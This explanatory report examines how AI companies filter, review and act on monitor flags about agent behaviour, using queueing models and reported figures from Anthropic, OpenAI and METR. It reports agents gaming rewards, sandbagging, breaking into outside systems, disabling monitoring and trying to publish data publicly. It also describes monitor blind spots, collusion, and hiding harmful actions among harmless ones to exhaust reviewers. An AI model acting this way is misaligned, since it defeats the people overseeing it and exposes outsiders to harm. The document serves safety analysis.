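|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in random order | 500 | 5 | 0.9% |
| The highest-scoring flags | 500 | 58 | 12% |
| Flags that the second model keeps | 485 | 86 | 18% |

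The higher precision should also help the reviewers. Under the earlier assumptions about how rarity affects reviewers, they would recognise about 74 of the 86 harmful actions, compared with 49 of the 58 at the top of the ranking. No person reads the flags the second model dismisses, so the nine or ten harmful actions among them still count as unread.

The improvement depends on the second model being much better than the first at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If its scores followed normal distributions, it would need an AUC of about 0.98 on the flagged actions, compared with 0.92 for the first check. Anthropic's auto mode suggests that this is achievable. The figures given earlier imply that its slower reasoning step kept about 89% of the overreaching actions that the fast filter had caught and 4.7% of the harmless actions that the filter had wrongly flagged. However, the 89%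 figure comes from only 52 cases. Other monitors are also far weaker. The second model in the example is 22 times as likely to keep a harmful action as a harmless one, while Abbasi and colleagues' figures for the monitor they tested, AlignmentCheck, imply a ratio of about 5.

The company would also have to test the second model on flagged actions, because the harmless actions that are easiest to recognise never get flagged. Suppose the model keeps 4% of ordinary harmless actions but 10% of flagged harmless ones. It would then pass on almost 1,100 items, and reviewers who read 500 of them in random order would find about 39 harmful actions, fewer than with the original ranking. The two methods find the same number when the model keeps about 6.5% of flagged harmless actions. Above that rate, the company would have to rank the items the model keeps instead of having reviewers read them in random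 order.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a set of rules for the cheap stage and a language model as the auditor in the expensive one. Another model refines both the rules and the auditor's instructions. The paper reports substantially lower auditing costs on a public benchmark and in simulated groups of agents. Language models played the agents and their adversaries, so these tests may leave out kinds of attack that such models would not produce.

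### What each stage loses

AI reviewers add stages to the earlier end-to-end calculation:

recall = P(monitored) × P(flagged, if monitored) × P(kept, if flagged) × P(summary includes the evidence, if kept) × P(recognised, if the evidence is there)

The example has so far assumed that the company monitors every action and that summaries leave nothing out. The table relaxes both assumptions.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful actions left of 100 |
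|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the action | 98% | 98 |
| The first check flags it | 95% | 93 |
| The second model keeps it | 90% | 84 |
| The summary includes the evidence | 95% | 80 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 87% | 69 |

Each stage works at least 87% of the time, but the company still misses 31 of the 100 harmful actions.

Summaries are particularly risky for long transcripts, which may need several rounds in which a model summarises the parts and then summarises those summaries. If each round keeps the decisive detail 95% of the time, three rounds keep it only 86% of the time. A strong model that reads only the final summary cannot recover evidence that an earlier round left out.

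A summary can also steer the person who reads it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agent's influence was smaller than that figure suggests. But a reviewer who sees only a model's account of a flagged action has little basis for challenging it.

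Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if the company measures each stage on the actions that the earlier stages let through. If it tests every stage separately on the same kind of sample, it has to assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Two AI models may instead have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of harm that neither recognises. The effect depends on how the company combines them. Suppose each recognises 90% of harmful actions:

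| What people see | Recall if mistakes are unrelated | Recall if both miss the same actions |
|---|---|---|
| Only actions that both models flag | 81% | 90% |
| Actions that either model flags | 99% | 90% |

When both models must flag an action before it reaches a person, a shared blind spot makes recall higher than the product of the two models' recall rates, because the second model misses actions the first had already missed. A shared blind spot does harm when a company adds the second model to catch what the first one misses, because the second misses the same actions.

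The invented company's check fails to flag five harmful actions a week. Adding a second check with the same 95% recall and unrelated mistakes would reduce that to one every four weeks. But if neither check can recognise four of the five, four a week would still go unflagged, and a third check with the same blind spot wouldn't change that. With the earlier 1 in 1,000 chance that a missed action causes a catastrophe, a company that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would calculate that the second check had cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe caused by unflagged actions from 23% to 1.3%, when it had only cut it to 19%.

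Both models can also raise false alarms on the same actions. The company expects 400 harmless actions to get through both stages because it assumes the second model dismisses 96% of the first one's false alarms. If the same features mislead both models, many more will get through and use up the review budget.

### Fifty reviews a week at Anthropic

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Each transcript covers a stretch of work and can contain many actions. Before people read anything, automated systems filter the flags and an AI model summarises them. In its August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI has a similar gap, since it lists reliability standards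 for human reviewers as future work.

The figures of 100,000 flags a week and 50 reviews come from Anthropic, but Pistillo and colleagues inferred the total number of transcripts. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty reviews would then cover between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. This calculation combines numbers from separate Anthropic documents and applies only to the company's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues also give a more cautious figure of less than 0.01%. For OpenAI, they infer from its published numbers that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to people for review.

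Reviewing a tiny share of flags can still be enough if few of them are genuine. If genuine flags were as common at Anthropic as at the invented company, there would be about 940 a week, and 50 reviews could catch at most 5% of them. If there were only 30, a good filter could send all of them to human reviewers. Anthropic could find out more by having people read a random sample of the flags that its filter dismisses. Even if 500 such reviews found nothing, there could still be up to about 600 genuine cases a week among the dismissed flags.

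The missing evaluation matters because monitoring is part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe to use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, calls sabotage highly plausible if AI models do significant technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood depends on whether the models have dangerous goals and how well people monitor and oversee them. The company rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible" and listed internal monitoring among its safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

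Some agent activity also never reaches the first stage of monitoring, so a better filter would not catch it. In August, Anthropic announced that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so some of this use had previously gone unmonitored. OpenAI reports monitoring "most" of the settings in which it deploys its models. Pistillo and colleagues add that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring".

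### A search through 133 million exchanges

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic discovered the gap in 2026 and used an AI model to search the chats from that period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

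Nobody could read 133 million exchanges, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, go through everything that people had written on the platforms in that period and flag harmful biological content. Staff then set aside transcripts with a known explanation:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges without the classifiers | about 133 million |
| Transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
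| Left after setting aside 757 from Anthropic's own teams | 440 |
| Left after setting aside 378 from red-teaming | 62 |

*Red-teaming* means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

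This is strong evidence about misuse that Sonnet 5 can recognise. If the model catches 90% of such conversations and its misses are unrelated, the chance that it would miss three out of three is 1 in 1,000. A random sample would give much weaker evidence. If staff had read 500 exchanges at random and found nothing, up to about 800,000 of the 133 million could still have been harmful.

The calculation fails if one contractor disguised three conversations in the same way, because the model might then miss all three for the same reason. The search also started from what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking request that received a dangerous answer, which was more likely with the usual safeguards off.

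Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts is a weakness too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been, at 95% confidence. A team the size of the invented company's could have read the other 348 in less than a week.

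The search also covered only a gap that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, and it now says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In another incident on the same platforms, contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

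### How often AI auditors are right

METR also had to rely on AI models when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. At a million tokens each, the transcripts alone would take one person more than 30 working years to read. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the material, and in its report it described the AI agents it used as "often unreliable".

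A study that appears to be Hall and Thompson's measured how well AI models do this kind of work. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of *reward hacking* in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well without doing what its developers intended, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its work. Detection of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, was lower, at 71% to 81%. The auditors also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

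At that ratio, 40% of the alarms were real, a much higher precision than the invented company's reviewers get from either method. But the ratio depends on the base rate. Assuming the 98% recall applies to the same cases, the table shows the false positive rate the ratio implies at three base rates, and how many of the company's 9,999 harmless flags would raise an alarm at each of those rates.

| Share of logs with misbehaviour | Implied false positive rate | Harmless flags the auditor would keep | Precision at the company |
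|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 148 | 39% |
| 2% | 3% | 300 | 24% |
| 10% | 16% | 1,633 | 5% |

This auditor would outperform the second model in the running example at either of the two lower base rates. At the highest base rate, it would send people more than three times as many flags as they can read. A company therefore needs to know the false positive rate before it can use such a result.

The sandbagging figures are less certain because every case was synthetic. Real sandbagging might be harder to recognise, just as real weapons are harder for airport officers to spot than projected ones. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

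Researchers use artificial cases because they need many labelled examples of behaviour that is rare in ordinary use. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, with a focus on reward hacking and sandbagging. It includes both unprompted misbehaviour and runs in which METR prompted the model to misbehave. METR released 7,179 of the transcripts and held back the rest so that developers could not train on them. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, takes some of its test material from MALT. If companies choose their auditors by performance on the same few datasets, all of those auditors could miss a kind of misbehaviour that the datasets leave out.

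Many false alarms may come from agents that tried honestly and failed. An honest failure and a cheat can both end with a claim of success that the work does not support. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell them apart, and counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. The researchers gave each monitor different amounts of evidence about the same runs, such as only the task and the agent's final report, or those plus a complete log of the agent's actions and their results. The paper concludes that more capable monitors are better at distinguishing reward hacking from honest failure.

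The researchers measured capability by whether the model could do the task itself. A Gemini model from Google succeeded in nine of ten attempts, a small model with 8 billion parameters in two, and one with 3 billion in none. This is a single task with few attempts, but the result is plausible, since a reviewer who could not have solved a problem may struggle to recognise a fake solution. The researchers' standards included a false alarm rate of at most 20% on honest failures. At the invented company, a second model that kept 20% of harmless flags would pass on 2,000 of them, four times what people can read.

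### Does AI filtering give false assurance?

The arguments for AI filtering are coverage, consistency and cost. Anthropic's contractor exchanges and most of METR's evidence would have gone unread without a model. Models also don't tire, whereas people in the test that Hyrax summarised blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

An AI reviewer's consistency is a disadvantage when it is wrong. If an agent repeats the same harmful action ten times, and human reviewers have an independent 30% chance of missing each one, they will almost certainly catch at least one. An AI reviewer that doesn't recognise the action as harmful may dismiss all ten, even if its average recall is higher than theirs.

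Different models can also make the same mistake. Advani's five judges all did poorly at detecting false success, and confident closing statements misled them. A majority vote in such a case would mostly repeat the error. Models can also share an error because they all read the same transcript, which may leave out decisive evidence such as the final state of a database.

Training can also create shared blind spots. If developers penalise an agent whenever a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and a second monitor of the same type would probably miss them too. Anthropic tried to avoid this when it built a classifier for its training environments, which it modified so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

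An AI reviewer might also deliberately let another system's misbehaviour pass. Pistillo and colleagues list such collusion among the ways monitoring can fail, and note that a company may not be able to tell which models to trust. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to be misaligned. Human review may offer little protection against collusion. Pistillo and colleagues, citing *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) among other works, warn that human review may become less reliable as agents take on more abstract tasks, such as setting research priorities.

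There is some evidence that a model will criticise its own developer. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether a draft of the August risk report misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model spent 24 minutes on the review, declared its conflict of interest and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The review shows that the model can find and report some faults, but nobody knows how many it missed.

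Correlated errors are a stronger reason to doubt estimates of the remaining risk than to avoid using a filter. At the invented company, people see 86 harmful actions with the filter and 58 without it. If the second model shares the first check's blind spots, the five harmful actions that were never flagged stay hidden, but they would also be hidden without the filter. If the company then asks a third model to check the dismissed flags, and that model has the same blind spots as the second, it will find none of the nine or ten harmful actions among them. The company will wrongly conclude that its filter has perfect recall.

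If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the original scores, it dismisses about 6 of the 58 harmful actions that people would have read under the ranking alone. It finds many more in exchange, but that is a bad trade if those six include the most damaging. The company can recover one or two dismissed harmful actions a week by using its 15 spare weekly reviews to have people read the 29 highest-scoring flags, whatever the second model decides. Fifteen reviews are enough because the model will already have sent about half of those flags to reviewers.

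Reviewers who spent the same 15 reviews a week on a random audit of dismissed flags would find a harmful action only about once every 67 weeks, because one in 1,000 of those flags is harmful. The more accurate the filter, the harder it is for people to measure what it misses. Seeded tests are a better use of reviewers' time. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend that companies report separately how many flags AI agents resolve without a person at each stage.

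A company can also make its AI reviewers less alike. Using models from different developers may help, but the same misleading transcript could still fool them. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as network logs or the contents of a database, addresses that problem. For example, a reviewer with access to payment records can check whether an agent issued the refund it claims, without having to judge how convincing the claim sounds.

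## Allowing, delaying or blocking the actions left unreviewed

An unread action does damage only if it takes effect. How much harm a cut-off does therefore depends on what the company does with the flags below it. It can choose between three defaults:

- let the unread actions proceed
- hold them until someone reads them
- refuse them

So far, the invented company has let unreviewed actions proceed. The table compares allowing, delaying and blocking them, assuming that reviewers check the 500 highest-scoring flagged actions before they take effect and recognise every harmful one.

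| Default for the 9,594 unread flags | Harmful actions that take effect each week | Harmless actions lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 42 | 0 | None |
| Hold | 5 | None refused, but 9,557 join the queue | Grows every week |
| Refuse | 5 | 9,557 | None |

Five harmful actions were never flagged by the check, so they take effect whether unreviewed flagged actions are allowed, delayed or blocked. Blocking every flagged action that no one reviewed stops the other 37 harmful actions. This lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 89% to 23%, the same as if a hundred people read every flag.

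In return, the company loses 9,557 harmless actions a week, or just under 1% of its agents' harmless work. It loses 258 harmless actions for every harmful one it stops. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if an average missed harmful action harms the company more than 258 times as much as refusing a harmless one.

This ratio is higher further down the list. The company would refuse 59 harmless actions for each harmful one between ranks 501 and 2,000, and about 670 below that. It could refuse the actions ranked 501 to 2,000 and let those below them proceed. It could also set the default by type of action, so that unreviewed file edits proceed but unreviewed database deletions do not. Refusing an action can itself do harm, for example if it blocks an urgent security update or stops an agent halfway through moving a database.

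Holding an action only postpones the choice between allowing and blocking it. The company's reviewers can read only 5% of its flags, so it will eventually have to release or refuse the other 95% unread. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building rules into agents' software, requires refusal when no one reviews a held action in time. In one example, an agent's purchase order for €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision, after which the system denies it. Besanson argues that if the system approved undecided orders instead, human review would have no effect whenever reviewers were overloaded.

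### How a backlog grows

*AI Space Physics* (2026) models a review backlog with a simple sum:

B(t + 1) = max(0, B(t) + A(t) − R)

Here B is the number of items waiting, A is the number that arrive in a period, and R is the number that people can review in that period. If A exceeds R on average, the backlog grows without limit. At the company it grows by 10,094 − 500 = 9,594 flags a week and reaches almost 500,000 after a year. If reviewers worked in order of arrival, a flag that arrived at the end of that year would wait 19 years. If they worked in order of score, they would read the highest-scoring flags in the week they arrived and never reach most of the others.

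Waits can be long even when reviewers can keep up. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of flags that arrive each week and μ is the number that the team can review. The formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the team works like a single fast reviewer. It gives a long-run average and applies only if λ is smaller than μ. With μ = 500 and a 40-hour working week:

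| Flags held each week | Average time to a decision | Average number of flags in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 48 minutes | 9 |
| 490 | 4 hours | 49 |
| 499 | 40 hours | 499 |
| 500 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 490 to 499 flags adds less than 2% to the workload but makes the average wait ten times as long. A busy team has little spare time to catch up after a run of long reviews or an unusually large number of flags. Ranking makes high-scoring flags wait less and low-scoring flags wait longer, but it doesn't shorten the average wait unless high-scoring flags are quicker to review.

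These figures are approximate. At 499 flags a week, the average wait takes decades to settle, so a team that started with an empty queue would have shorter waits at first. But other waits would be longer, because agents also work at night and at weekends and one faulty agent can raise many flags at once. To keep the average wait to about an hour, the company could hold about 450 actions a week, or 4.5% of its flags.

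*Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI-assisted work, concludes that a long queue also increases the total delay caused by careful review, because every extra minute on one item holds up all the others. It adds that AI assistance can stabilise an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human time needed, including time spent redoing work because of missed errors.

A sudden surge of flags can overwhelm a team that normally keeps up. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review about 50 a week, which is roughly Anthropic's rate. Reading them all would take 100 weeks, even with no new flags. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could probably work faster in an emergency. Flags from a single incident are also likely to share a cause, so reviewers might need to read only a few before stopping the agents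 responsible. Until then, the agents could do more damage and trigger more flags.

### Review before and after an action

Reviewing an action before it runs can prevent all of its harm, but the action has to wait. There is no delay if the review happens afterwards, but some or all of the harm may already have happened.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in later review into the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster flagging and a shorter queue could have saved at most 18 minutes. Reviewers therefore need the authority and the means to stop an agent, as well as time to review flags.

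Late review still helps if someone can undo the harm. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, partly because version control keeps earlier versions that the user can inspect and restore. The deadline for review depends on what Besanson calls the reversibility window, the time during which someone can undo an action without added cost. If reviews take four hours and a bank can recall a payment for only one hour, the company has to add reviewers, flag payments earlier or block them.

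Late review also helps when an agent would otherwise repeat a harmful action. In an earlier example, the company's agents overwrote backups 20 times a week. If a reviewer noticed this after a month and the company withdrew the agents' permission to overwrite backups, this change would still prevent about 960 of the year's 1,040 overwrites.

A review can improve the next version of the system even when it comes too late to limit the damage. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks involved and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

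In high-stakes settings, where one action can do irreparable harm, these benefits are no substitute for stopping the action beforehand.

### Capping reviewers' workload

An organisation that holds actions for review can also limit how many reach its reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. Above this cap, the organisation would have to slow its agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. To tell whether reviewers are coping, it would track how long requests have been waiting, how quickly reviewers approve them and how many planted errors they catch.

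A simulation suggests that capping the number of reviews might make oversight safer when reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a guard that either lets an agent's action proceed or sends it to a person. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews and a test set of 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of all actions.

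Attackers could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer could check 25 actions. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get a malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Both results depend on an assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. They also depend on the guard's default, which is to allow every action it does not send for review. A guard that could also block actions could reduce the reviewer's workload without letting more dangerous actions through.

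Capping reviewers' work does not stop a backlog from growing unless the institution also limits how much work enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows this for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and courts. If the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage, hiring more reviewers only delays overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the team delays it by 2.6 years. An AI company has more control over its queue than a patent office does, because it decides how many agents to run.

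If the invented company held every flagged action for review, it would have to stop more than 95% of its agents' work to cut the number of flags from 10,094 to 450. Pausing agents to limit flags is practical only if few actions need human approval. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects.

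Anthropic has restricted the flow of work in a similar way. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, faster than it could vet them. Its monitors flagged suspicious environments for people to judge, but problems appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments, and it reinstated the flagged ones only after they were fixed.

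### Blocking first and alerting a person afterwards

After discovering that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a reviewer is slow to respond to an alert, the test now stays stopped, whereas before, the model could have carried on.

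Auto mode is more lenient, since it refuses only the one action and lets the agent try another way. Anthropic reports that a wrong refusal usually leads to only one retry. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user.

This leniency also gives an agent more chances to do harm. At the classifier's 17% miss rate, an agent that makes three different harmful attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if misses are independent. If the first refusal ended the task, the chance would be 17%. But auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, so this stricter rule would end a third of tasks that involve 100 harmless actions. Ending the task is easier to justify in a cybersecurity test, where an escape could harm outsiders and a false alarm wastes only one test run. Pistillo and colleagues observe that most blocking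 monitors stop only individual actions, and that agents keep searching for ways around them.

Anthropic describes a case from its own use in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. If the attempt had been allowed, a reviewer reading the transcript the next day would have found the report already public.

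People can still make mistakes when deciding what to release. Reviewers of Anthropic's training environments dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

### Fewer actions that need review

A company can also shorten the list by making its agents less able to do harm. Suppose 3,000 of the invented company's weekly flags concern data sent to outside addresses. These flags are spread evenly across its agents, but only one agent in ten needs to send data outside. Blocking outside connections for the others would remove about 2,700 flags and prevent any harmful transfers among them. Raising the check's threshold might remove as many flags, but any harmful transfers would still go ahead.

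Anthropic has taken this approach in its own systems by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or its model weights, and by setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. When one agent delegates work to another, Reid and colleagues recommend passing on only the permissions the task requires. Such limits work only if they are in force, which they were not in the tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins.

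If actions can be reversed, the company can review some of them afterwards instead of beforehand. For example, it could keep deleted files for 30 days or delay new payment rules by a day. But the extra time helps only if someone notices the problem. With almost 9,600 flags left unread each week, reviewers would not reach most of them within 30 days either, so the company would depend on employees noticing that their files were missing.

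With batch approval, a person reviews a whole plan instead of each step. If the company's flags came from tasks with 20 flagged steps each, it would have about 505 plans to review each week instead of 10,094 actions, although each plan would take longer to read. People may also pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than individual requests.

Batch approval is risky if an agent uses it to take actions the person did not mean to approve. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's shared history. Standing permissions can be even broader. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that approves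 certain commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect allow the agent to run anything, though auto mode ignores the broadest ones. A safer form of batch approval would list the permitted steps and require a new decision for anything else.

### Can a company afford to hold actions back?

The main objection to holding or refusing actions is that companies doing so will fall behind competitors that don't. Pistillo and colleagues explain that this pressure grows once agents do most of the work, because human review then accounts for more of the remaining delay. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make sessions about five times as fast, if the rest of the work took as long as before. AI companies also expect that an early lead could become permanent once models help to build their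 successors, which gives them more reason to avoid delays.

Anthropic also reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the gain is real, it is evidence against asking a person about every action, but not against blocking, because auto mode still refuses dangerous actions.

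The best reply to the objection is that a company can hold only some actions. The invented company could block every flagged action that its reviewers didn't check and still let through 99% of its agents' harmless actions. If it held only 450 high-stakes actions a week, they would wait less than an hour on average. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends pausing only the action under review so that the agent can continue routine work. This helps less when the rest of the task depends on the held action.

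Some evidence also suggests that companies will accept larger sacrifices. Besides the month-long freeze on its training environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 and paused development of most new features. But these measures were temporary, so they don't show that a company would accept a permanent delay. Anthropic has called for a verifiable, industry-wide way to coordinate the pace of development. If every company had to hold the same kinds of high-stakes actions for review, none would gain an advantage by letting them proceed unreviewed.
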